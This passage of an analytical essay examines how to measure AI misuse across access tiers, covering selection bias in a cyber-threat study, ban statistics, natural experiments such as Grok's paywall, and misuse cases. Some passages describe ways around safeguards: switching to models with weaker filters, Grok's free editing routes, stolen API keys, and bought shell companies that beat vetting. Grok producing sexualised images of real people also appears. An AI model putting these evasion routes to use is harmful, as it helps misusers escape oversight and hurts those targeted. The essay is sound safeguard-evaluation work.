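Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the score with skill removed, which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. The range of techniques also varied little with skill. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

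The correlation between skill and danger may be weak because AI now lets unskilled people do what used to take expertise, but the way the accounts entered the sample could also have weakened it. Suppose there are 1,000 misusers, of whom 400 are both skilled and dangerous, 100 are only skilled, 100 are only dangerous and 400 are neither. The correlation is 0.6. Now suppose the provider catches and documents half of the people in each of the first three groups but only a tenth of those in the last. The sample then contains 200 people who are both, 50 who are only skilled, 50 who are only dangerous and 40 who are neither, and the correlation falls to 0.24. Claude also graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in the grades would weaken the correlation further.

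The study includes only people who had already misused Claude, so it cannot show whether skilled people are more or less likely to misuse the system at all, which is what matters for vetted tiers. The weak correlation therefore does not show that professional credentials are useless for vetting.

### The missing comparison group

About 80 percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code. This sounds like evidence that the coding agent attracts or produces attackers, but it depends on how many ordinary accounts use Claude Code, which the study does not report. If s is that share, the comparison is

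odds ratio = (0.80 / 0.20) ÷ (s / (1 − s))

This ratio is the odds that a banned account used Claude Code divided by the odds that any account did. It equals the misuse rate among Claude Code users divided by the misuse rate among everyone else, if the 832 accounts are typical of all cyber misusers.

| Share of all accounts that use Claude Code | Odds ratio | Misuse rate among Claude Code users |
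|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 16 times as high as among others |
| 50% | 4 | 4 times as high |
| 80% | 1 | The same |
| 90% | 0.44 | Less than half as high |

The 832 accounts are probably not typical. Claude Code runs commands as well as discussing them, so its logs may contain more useful detail for investigators than chat logs do. If Claude Code accounts were twice as likely as chat accounts to have enough detail for the study, their true share among cyber misusers would be about 67 percent rather than 80, and every odds ratio in the table would halve.

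Guru and colleagues also found that people who used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. The comparison covers only banned users, so it doesn't show whether users of one product are more likely to be banned than users of another. The result is also odd, because the score gives extra points for using the API and Claude Code. Either those points are few or the chat users scored higher on something else. Perhaps chat users have to do something more alarming before anyone investigates them.

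The correlation test that economists apply to insurance records needs data on every customer, including those who never made a claim. A provider can get most of the same information with less data by using a case-control comparison, a method from epidemiology. It would draw a random sample of accounts it has not banned and record which product and tier each one uses. If it sampled 832 such accounts and half used Claude Code, the estimated odds ratio would be 4, with a 95 percent range from about 3.2 to 5.0. The provider would not have to reveal how many customers it has.

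Even a full comparison of this kind would reveal little about Anthropic's vetted tiers, because almost everyone in the sample must have been using ordinary access. The study period ended in March 2026, at about the time the company began relaxing its cyber safeguards for approved professionals.

### Why did risk scores rise?

Guru and colleagues divided the year into two halves. In the first half, 33.5 percent of the accounts had a risk score of medium or higher, and in the second half 56.1 percent did. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. If the halves were of similar size, the margin of error would be about 7 points on a rise of 22.6. Anthropic reads the rise as evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous, though it accepts that better detection may have contributed. At least four explanations fit the figures:

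| Explanation | Kind of effect | Data that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier people began using Claude | Adverse selection | People present in both halves behave as before, and the rise comes from new arrivals |
| The same people attempted more | Moral hazard | Individuals' requests become riskier over time while they use the same model |
| Newer models did more of the work | Uplift | Old and new models receive identical requests, and the new ones give more harmful help |
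| Anthropic noticed or documented more of the serious cases | None | Current classifiers, run on stored records from the first half, find serious cases that earlier ones missed |

The scoring method makes the third explanation hard to separate from the first two. Up to 35 points depend partly on whether the model could provide the harmful help, so a better model can raise a user's score even if the user behaves the same way. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of 6 points is enough to increase the share above the threshold from 33.5 to 56.1 percent. The repeat of the RAND break-in challenges with newer versions of Claude suggests that models improved a great deal in this period.

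Better detection would have to be very uneven to explain the whole rise. Of every 1,000 accounts from the first half, 335 were medium risk or higher and 665 were low risk. If Anthropic kept finding low-risk accounts at the same rate, it would need to find about 850 of the riskier ones to reach 56.1 percent, roughly two and a half times as many as before. Alternatively, it could have found the same 335 riskier accounts while only 262 low-risk ones had enough detail for the study, perhaps because automated systems took over the simple bans and nobody wrote them up. Neither change seems likely to explain the whole rise, but each could explain part of it.

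Guru and colleagues point to changes in what people asked for as well as in the scores. Account discovery, finding valid user accounts inside a network an attacker has already entered, became 8.9 percent more common, and phishing became 8.6 percent less common. The typical number of techniques per account stayed at 16. This pattern suggests that people moved to later stages of an attack rather than using more techniques. It fits the uplift explanation well, because people have more reason to ask for work inside a network when an agent can do it. It would also fit if new users already had access to networks.

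The study supports a claim about shares better than one about numbers. It describes the number of malicious users as growing, but the percentage among selected accounts could rise just as easily if that number were shrinking.

Individuals would be hard to track through these records because a ban ends the record, and the person may return under another name. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some new accounts may therefore belong to people Anthropic has already banned, which would make moral hazard look like the arrival of new people.

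Misusers also choose which models to use. The same report describes a campaign by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, to copy Claude's abilities. MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If misuse rates are higher on a new model, part of the reason may be that the most determined misusers switched to it first.

A provider may have deleted the old records it would need to replay. According to Forrester, the mandatory retention period for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models is 30 days. A provider that deletes ordinary traffic on that schedule cannot run this year's classifier on last year's requests. To do so, it would have to set aside a random sample of records in advance and protect the users' privacy.

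### When the provider watches one tier more closely

The most direct way to compare tiers is to divide bans by accounts in each. Even with both numbers, the result can be wrong because a provider records only the misuse it notices:

recorded rate = true misuse rate × detection rate

Suppose a provider has a general tier and a vetted tier, and 0.5 percent of users in each misuse the system. The provider catches 40 percent of misusers in the general tier and 80 percent in the vetted tier, which has fewer accounts and more reviewers. The recorded misuse rates are therefore 0.2 percent and 0.4 percent. Misuse seems twice as common in the vetted tier, and the provider might debate whether its vetting has failed or vetted users have become careless, though neither has happened.

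Mistaken bans can widen the false gap. A penetration tester's requests look much like a burglar's, so wrongful bans may be more common among security professionals:

| | General tier | Vetted tier |
|---|---|---|
| True misuse rate | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Detection rate | 40% | 80% |
| Recorded rate without mistaken bans | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| Innocent users banned by mistake | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Recorded rate with mistaken bans | 0.30% | 0.90% |

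Misuse could also be harder to detect in the vetted tier, because Anthropic exempts some trusted organisations from data retention and relaxed filters produce fewer alerts. The tiers also have different rules, so the same action may count as misuse in one and not in the other. For example, writing an exploit for an authorised test is normal work in Red Team Access but a blocked request in the general tier.

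Providers monitor their products unequally. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, extra automated safeguards apply to models that the company rates High or Critical for cyber risk, including the specialised models in its vetted tier. The safeguards on its API also differ from those on Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic reports that its filters trigger more often on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5, because the newer model is more capable and the company wants a wider safety margin. More alerts on Fable 5.1 are therefore not evidence that its users are more likely to attempt misuse.

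A provider's response to an alert can move people between tiers. Early in 2026, OpenAI's filters could cut off an account's access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the account could regain it by joining the Trusted Access pilot. Suppose a vetted tier has 1,500 members, including 3 misusers, and 500 flagged users, including 25 misusers, then pass the checks and join. The tier's misuse rate rises from 0.2 to 1.4 percent, although nobody's conduct has changed. The other 475 new members are honest users whom the filter flagged by mistake, and they have good reason to want vetted access.

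A provider can measure its detection rate with planted tests. Its staff could open accounts in each tier, follow identical scripts of simulated misuse against practice targets, and count how many of the accounts the monitoring team catches. A hundred tests in each tier would easily distinguish a detection rate of 40 percent from one of 80 percent. So few are enough because the staff produce the misuse themselves. However, real attackers may hide their misuse better than staff following a script.

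Another method estimates the total number of misusing accounts by comparing two separate sources of detection. Suppose classifiers identify 200 misusing accounts, and victims and other outsiders report 100, of which 40 are already on the classifiers' list. The classifiers caught 40 percent of the cases that outsiders reported. If they also caught 40 percent of all cases, there are about 500 in total. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Flagrant cases are probably more likely to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low. Anthropic uses both classifiers and user reports on parts of Claude.ai, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), so it has the data to try this method for at least one product.

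### Total bans

The largest published figures cover every kind of violation. Anthropic's transparency page (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, and earlier versions from February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 give totals for the preceding periods. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
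|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic does not publish user numbers with its ban counts, so the rise could come from more customers, more misuse per customer, stricter enforcement or a few operators who opened accounts in bulk. The 832 accounts in the cyber study amount to less than 0.06 percent of the bans in the second half of 2025 alone, and the totals do not show how many bans were for cyber misuse.

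The reasons the page lists for bans have also changed. The August 2025 version mentions violations of the usage policy. By January 2026, the list also included violations of the terms of service and the supported regions policy, so the totals may now include people whose only offence was using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. The list changed before the jump in 2026, so this change does not explain the jump.

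Revenue is an imperfect substitute for the missing number of users. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Bans grew about 16.5 times over the same period, so bans per dollar hardly changed. But existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, so the number of customers grew much more slowly than revenue. Bans per customer therefore probably rose, though revenue doesn't account for the many people who use Claude for free.

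If Anthropic decided the appeals correctly, at least 42,000 of its bans in the first half of 2026 were mistakes. If people who never appealed had been wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, the figure would be about 1.2 million. That is probably far too high, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. The success rate of appeals more than tripled while bans increased, which suggests that enforcement may have become less accurate as it expanded, although a more lenient appeals process could have produced the same change.

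### No published misuse rates by tier

As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have published misuse rates by access tier together with the number of users in each tier. Each published figure supplies only one part of the calculation.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no total of banned accounts, but it lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in April 2026, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European child-safety programme, so there were about 14 reports per 100,000 weekly users. This is not a misuse rate, because one user can generate several reports and many people use ChatGPT at some point in six months without using it every week. OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased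 sharply this year* (2025), a summary of an Ars Technica article. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from better detection.

European law requires large online services to publish more, but it does not require them to break the figures down by tier. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company sorts its enforcement actions by type of violation, method of detection and restriction imposed. One piece of content can lead to several actions, and the figures count some warnings as suspensions. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature, but warns against using the number for any other purpose. In Google's report for the first half of 2025, the tables of government orders have columns for services such as Search and YouTube but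 none for Gemini, its AI assistant. Briefly notes that Google also reports how much child abuse material it passes to the authorities, but not how much of it involves AI.

OpenAI's reports on malicious users describe cases in detail but give few totals. The February 2026 edition describes a romance scam aimed at men in Indonesia, run through a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer (summarised in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026)). In October, OpenAI described a Russian operation that ran a fake think-tank in Latin America but, as CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* notes, did not disclose how many accounts were involved. Investigators choose such cases because they are instructive, so counting them cannot produce a rate of misuse.

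Vetted tiers are small enough that vague membership numbers are nearly useless for estimating misuse rates. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company was expanding its scheme to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. If OpenAI had then banned five individuals, the misuse rate would be 0.25 percent with 2,000 individual members and 0.06 percent with 9,000. Anthropic's stock market prospectus, as The Indian Express describes it, counts customers by spending. It reports more than 11,900 who each brought in at least $100,000 in a year, but these customers need not overlap much with the members of any vetted tier.

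A provider could publish a useful comparison without disclosing its customer numbers. Suppose it announced that the vetted tier has 1 percent of its accounts and 3 percent of its bans for cyber misuse, and that in planted tests it caught 80 percent of simulated misusers in that tier and 40 percent in the general tier. The recorded misuse rate would be about three times as high in the vetted tier as in the general tier. Since misusers in the vetted tier are twice as likely to be caught, the true rate would be about one and a half times as high, if mistaken bans were rare and both tiers used the same definition of misuse.

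## Sudden changes in who has access

What providers publish is not enough to calculate misuse rates by tier, but outsiders can sometimes watch what happens when a provider abruptly changes who may use a tool. Such an event is a natural experiment if it divides people almost as arbitrarily as a lottery would, for reasons unrelated to how any particular user was about to behave. Researchers can then compare the same people before and after the change. Because other things may have changed in the same week, they usually also subtract the change among people the rule did not touch:

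effect = (after − before, for affected users) − (after − before, for unaffected users)

Economists use a method called difference in differences to compare the change in a group whose access changed with the change in a group whose access did not. It works if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. When a rule sets a cutoff for access, such as a minimum age, researchers can instead compare people just above it with people just below it.

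### Grok's paywall

In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI owned both the chatbot Grok and the social network X. Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask for an altered version, which Grok posted publicly. The feature was free within a daily limit. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress people in photographs rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

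Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues also report an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) gives an estimate based on images sampled for a European non-profit. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports a one-day count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

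| Source of estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Two AI models classified 525,000 images, with some checks by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 images drawn at random | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | One AI model classified 20,000 images requested by 8,500 users, with 100 checked by hand | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
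| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Count of images Grok posted to X | 85% were sexually suggestive or nudifying, about 6,700 an hour |

The shares differ partly because the studies define sexualised images differently. The Center's definition includes swimwear, for instance, and Conger and colleagues counted only women. None of the definitions considers whether the person in the picture had consented, so the figures measure sexualised images rather than abuse. Estimates of total volume also differ. Oh's count implies about 190,000 images of all kinds a day, while Conger and colleagues' total averages about 490,000. Anyone measuring the effect of a rule therefore has to use the same method before and after it. The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that total a range of about 19,000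 to 28,000.

On 9 January, people who tagged Grok on X began receiving replies that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images. A subscription cost $8 a month, according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that the standalone Grok app remained free. According to Tech Brew, users without a subscription could also still edit images on X by selecting a picture and clicking "Edit image".

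X defended the paywall as a way to hold people to account. Its UK managing director said the paywall linked the feature to identifiable subscribers, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* similarly argues that paying users are easier to trace and find it harder to return after a ban. But Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods.

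### What the paywall data would have to show

Requiring payment might have kept abusers out, charged them without stopping them, or led people to subscribe in order to abuse the tool. X could distinguish these effects by tracking individual accounts.

| | Accounts that had made sexualised images for free | Accounts that subscribed after 9 January |
|---|---|---|
| Payment screened out abusers | Few subscribe, and few continue through the free routes | Mostly make ordinary requests |
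| Payment merely charged abusers | Many subscribe and carry on as before | Mostly made sexualised images before subscribing |
| New subscribers joined for the abuse | May do either | Many had never made such images, and start soon after paying |

The last case is adverse selection into the paid tier. All three could happen at once, so the useful result would be the number of accounts in each group.

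According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which treats verified users as paying subscribers, these users requested 22 percent of Grok's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If nobody new had subscribed and existing subscribers had kept requesting images at the same rate, output would have dropped from about 490,000 images a day to about 108,000. A much higher figure would mean that people were subscribing to get the feature, or that existing subscribers were using it more. A much lower one would mean that something besides the paywall was holding subscribers back. Conger and colleagues report that the limit significantly reduced the number of images, which is compatible with output near, well above or well below 108,000 a day.

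The second check uses the kind of image. AI Forensics found that the share showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10 percent by 13–14 January. Suppose the paywall caused this simply by removing non-payers. Subscribers must then have had a rate under 10 percent all along, and everyone else a rate of about 65 percent, to produce the original average:

0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% ≈ 53%

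Such a large difference between payers and non-payers is hard to believe. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs users altered, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. AI Forensics suggests a more likely explanation, that X had added safeguards. Daily figures would help settle the question, because a paywall changes who can ask from its first hour, while a filter has an effect only once the company installs it.

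X announced such a filter on 14 January. Grok's account would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that the block was not yet working. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test in which Grok undressed a male reporter in photographs for free through the app, the website and the chat window on X.

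### Why the paywall is a poor experiment

The paywall was the only announced change for five days, too short a time to see whether people who gave up at first would later subscribe. The public counts for those days are also misleading because they cover only what Grok posted on X. They cannot distinguish people who stopped from people who moved to the app, where images stay private. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Without a comparable sample from before 9 January, this finding cannot show whether the paywall led people to move to the app.

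Publicity also makes the paywall's effect hard to isolate. Output had risen fourteenfold in nine days, and a craze that grows so fast may fade as quickly without any new rule. News coverage taught curious people what Grok could do, while governments gave them reasons to stop. Musk had warned users on 3 January that illegal content would have consequences, and on 12 January the British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. X introduced the paywall in response to the abuse, and companies tend to act when misuse is at its peak, after which it often falls whatever they do.

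Revenue figures cannot show whether abusers subscribed. Appfigures' *X is Betting the Farm on Features* (2026) estimates that X kept $16 million from mobile payments in April, about 6 percent less than in March. Even 100,000 new subscribers paying $8 a month would add at most $800,000, or 5 percent of April's total, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. X's own records could show whether abusers subscribed. The European Commission ordered the company to preserve its data on Grok until the end of 2026, and Ofcom has used its legal powers to collect extensive information for its investigation, which was still undecided in October.

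Rules that differ between countries make better experiments, because a user's location usually has little to do with any plan to misuse Grok. By October 2026 xAI had stopped UK users of the standalone chatbot from generating, viewing or sharing pornographic content, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). Suppose sexualised requests then fell by 60 percent in Britain and by 20 percent in a similar country without the restriction. Difference in differences would attribute 40 percentage points of the British fall to the rule. Researchers would also need to count British users who connected through a foreign server to avoid the block. A second opportunity came in early December, when an EU ban on nudification tools took effect, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

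### Whether blocked users stop or move

A blocked user who goes elsewhere does the same harm where the provider can't see it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) studies two events that might have deterred deepfake pornography. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider cut it off.

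Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other sites for 48 weeks. One is the anonymous forum 4chan, and they call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. For each section devoted to deepfakes, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of the site's other pornographic sections that had closely tracked the deepfake section before April. They estimated the effect as the gap that opened between the deepfake section and its control afterwards. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had been the affected one.

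| Section | Posts per week compared with the synthetic control | Rank of the divergence among sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The probability of ranking first of 27 by chance is about 0.04. On 4chan, the probability could not be lower than 0.1 because there were only ten sections to compare. The site had also been offline for most of the two weeks before the vote. Of 1,000 opening posts sampled from 4chan's requests section, 86 percent asked for sexual fakes, most of them apparently of private individuals such as classmates and colleagues.

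Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between sites. Their results show that deepfake activity on the remaining sites did not fall, but they are weaker evidence that the same people moved, because the study counted posts and could not track individuals between sites. MrDeepfakes had only 1,880 contributors in its lifetime, according to an earlier count cited in the study. Website A alone gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, or some 2,560 over 23 weeks. If all 1,880 had moved there, they would account for about three quarters of that increase, or more if the 2,560 includes people counted again after two months without posting. It is unlikely that all of them moved, because the 1,880 built up over seven years and many had probably stopped posting.

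Better image generators could have produced the same pattern. They would increase posts in the AI sections without affecting the comparison sections, and on Website B only the section defined by AI grew significantly. Website A's activity also began to diverge in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or that a British compliance deadline on 16 March may have contributed, but their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

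Unlike closing a site, which removes a place to share images, a paywall removes a tool, but people can replace that too. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, links the growing threat to image and video generators such as Stable Diffusion and Wan, which people can download and run themselves. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that of 172 named users who posted sexual fakes, 71 had begun in other roles, such as asking others to make them. Some switched after contact with members who taught the techniques. More than 95 percent of posts were anonymous, so the named users may be unusually committed.

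The Grok wave gives some reason to think that casual users behave differently from forum members, who had already sought out a dedicated community and are the most likely to find a substitute. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while Oh found that the five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79. If most of Grok's users would otherwise have gone to such sites, those sites should have been far busier before Grok made the images easy to produce. The comparison misses images that people make privately on their own computers, and Grok's total includes mild ones. Still, it suggests that easy access created most of the activity, and that many of these people would stop if access became difficult again.

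### The Daybreak verification error

In August 2026, some individual users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier of relaxed safeguards for defensive security work, suddenly lost their access. OpenAI said it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed the affected accounts. It apologised and invited those who received an email to reapply under its current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access.

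OpenAI caused the removal and users could not have foreseen it, as a natural experiment requires. The removal also offers a rare view of what higher-tier users do once they have only general access. OpenAI could compare each affected user's requests in the weeks before and after the removal, then subtract the change among Blue users who kept their access.

That comparison requires the two groups to be alike, and they probably were not. The affected researchers were reportedly outside the United States and Europe, although OpenAI's explanation does not mention location. If so, a difference between the groups could reflect local laws, working hours or the other tools available in each region. OpenAI would do better to compare affected and unaffected users in the same countries, if there were any. The dates also overlap with a requirement that every individual Blue user register a physical security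 key by 1 September. Some of those who lost access would also have taken their work to another company's model, leaving OpenAI with records of only the people who stayed.

The error may be more useful for studying selection. If the faulty check admitted people whom a working one would have turned away, eligible and ineligible users had the same access for a time. Comparing their misuse rates over that period would show whether OpenAI's requirements identify riskier people. But if the ineligible users failed a location requirement, the comparison would measure the risk of a country's users and provide little evidence about identity checks. It would also need many accounts, because if 500 people were affected and 1 percent of them misused the tool, OpenAI would have only five cases to analyse.

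### Firms just over and just under a year old

Published entry rules create natural experiments. Anthropic admits a small security-testing firm without public credentials to Red Team Access only if its business registration is at least a year old, among other conditions. A firm registered 13 months ago is probably much like one registered 11 months ago, except that it can qualify. A regression discontinuity design compares such firms and looks for a jump in the outcome at the one-year cutoff.

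Many firms past the age cutoff never apply for access, and some younger firms gain it with other evidence, such as credit for discovering a vulnerability. The provider therefore has to divide the jump in misuse at the cutoff by the jump in access, as with the Oregon lottery.

Suppose 10 percent of such firms just under a year old have Red Team Access, compared with 60 percent of those just over a year. If 2.0 percent of the younger firms and 2.5 percent of the older ones break the rules, the effect of access is the 0.5-point difference in violations divided by the 0.5 difference in access, or 1 percentage point. This estimate applies only to firms that got access because they had reached one year old. Few firms reach that age in any month, so the provider would have to study common violations, such as testing an unlisted system, instead of serious misuse.

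Applicants cannot easily backdate an entry in a public registry, but they could get around the age threshold by buying a dormant company that is already old enough. If an extortionist did this, the company would appear just above the threshold, and researchers would mistake a selection effect for an effect of access. Warning signs would include a spike in the number of customers just over a year old and a recent change of owner in the registry. The safest sample is firms that registered before Anthropic published the rule and have not changed owners since, because they cannot have chosen their registration date to satisfy it.

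Waiting is a milder problem. A firm that learns the rule at ten months will apply two months later, so applicants will bunch just above the line even if nobody cheats. The provider should therefore compare all the security firms among its customers, whether or not they applied. It also has to make the comparison quickly, because every firm below the line soon crosses it.

An age threshold is harder to manipulate but less useful. Individuals must be 18 to join Daybreak Blue, and they can't change their date of birth. But in many countries people also become fully liable under criminal law at 18, which could change their conduct even if their access stayed the same. A pass mark on an application score would be more promising, because OpenAI's verification allows no retries or appeals, so an applicant who narrowly failed could not return with better answers.

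### Early and late approval

Reviews for Red Team Access take longer than Anthropic's target of two weeks, so similar firms may gain access at different times. A provider could compare firms that already have access with those still waiting, even without randomizing the order of review. It should include only applications that it eventually approved, because the waiting group otherwise includes firms that will be rejected. Many waiting firms already have Defense Access, so for them the comparison measures what Red Team Access adds to that lower tier.

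The length of the wait is not always random. Keen applicants apply on the first day, and well-organised firms send complete documents that a reviewer can approve quickly. A large customer may ask its account manager to speed up the review. If careful firms get through faster, the early group will look safer, and the comparison will understate the effect of access. A criminal with polished forgeries could also get through quickly, which would make the comparison overstate the effect.

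The provider can reduce these problems by comparing firms that applied in the same week, and by using delays the applicant did not cause. For example, if it assigns applications to reviewers in rotation, it could compare firms that happened to get slow reviewers with firms that got fast ones, provided that both groups of reviewers are equally strict. It can also check whether facts from before the application, such as the age of the account or the number of blocked requests, predict how long a firm waits. If they do, applicants or reviewers are influencing the order, and selection still affects the comparison.

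## Cases of misuse, stolen access and mistaken approval

A well-documented case of misuse can show how someone got access, what they did with it and which check failed. The largest public collection of cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes operations that Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to fake dating apps. The company chose them because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical.

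### Why the strongest models are almost absent

Nearly every case involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. The exception was illicit distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model without permission. Anthropic reported no other misuse of Fable, its strongest public model, or of the restricted Mythos.

For Fable, the best-supported explanation is the safeguards. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards. In biology, a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The classifiers on the stronger models left the researcher with Sonnet 4 and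 Haiku 4.5, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. In both cases, the work continued on other models.

Fable's routing may also hide some attempts, because a record organised by the model that answered would list a rerouted question under Opus.

Vetting cannot explain Fable's record, because anyone could use Fable. It might explain Mythos's record, but few organisations had that model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview went to about 50 organisations at first and 150 more in June. Even if Anthropic would have noticed every case, finding none among 200 organisations is compatible with a misuse rate as high as 3/200, or 1.5 percent, which would be poor for a vetted tier.

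Time matters too, because Fable 5 came out in June and was available for less than three of the nine months. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of release, after the US government barred foreign users and the company could not immediately check who its users were. Investigators also need time to find and document an operation.

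Anthropic's preference for notable cases probably does not explain the gap. Misuse of its strongest models would be among the most notable cases, although the company also has a commercial reason not to publicize it. The record suggests that Fable's safeguards deterred at least one determined group, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the vetting for Mythos works.

### Accounts in someone else's name

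In several of the cases, the person using Claude was not the person whose name was on the account.

| Who was acting | Whose account | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment | A company they had broken into | One API key, used for about three weeks |
| A lone French-speaking political activist | Anthropic customers whose keys were exposed | A month of attacks, reaching the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets |
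| A Russian-speaking extortionist | An AI company the extortionist had broken into | Attacks on that company and unrelated targets |
| Operators affiliated with Alibaba | Fraudulent accounts | More than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 |
| Customers of Moonshot, who thought they were using its Kimi model | Fraudulent accounts | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days |

Like any account theft, the use of these stolen keys is neither adverse selection nor moral hazard. The keys also did not necessarily make the thieves more capable. The ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian-speaking extortionist were already running their attacks when they switched to their victims' keys, which gave them free computing and made their activity look like the victims' in Anthropic's records.

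Expiring keys would have helped most. Under the seven-day limit that Anthropic now sets for Defense Access, a key stolen on a random day works for three and a half days on average and seven at most, compared with three weeks in the ShinyHunters case. The limit fails if the thief can still get into the owner's systems and take the next key. Some criminals infect a customer's computer and keep collecting new logins from it. A physical security key doesn't prevent this either, because it protects the login but not a session that is already open.

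Customers also need a reason to protect their credentials, since most of the harm from a theft falls on other people. OpenAI's trusted access terms give them one by making the customer responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. The rule addresses a form of moral hazard that the identity checks cannot prevent, which is carelessness by honest customers.

All the stolen keys that Anthropic describes appear to have given ordinary access, but Anthropic has also seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. The Russian-speaking extortionist tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. A key stolen from a vetted account would matter more than the ones in the table, because it would hide the thief's identity and also give them capabilities that ordinary accounts lack.

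### Distillation through hidden owners

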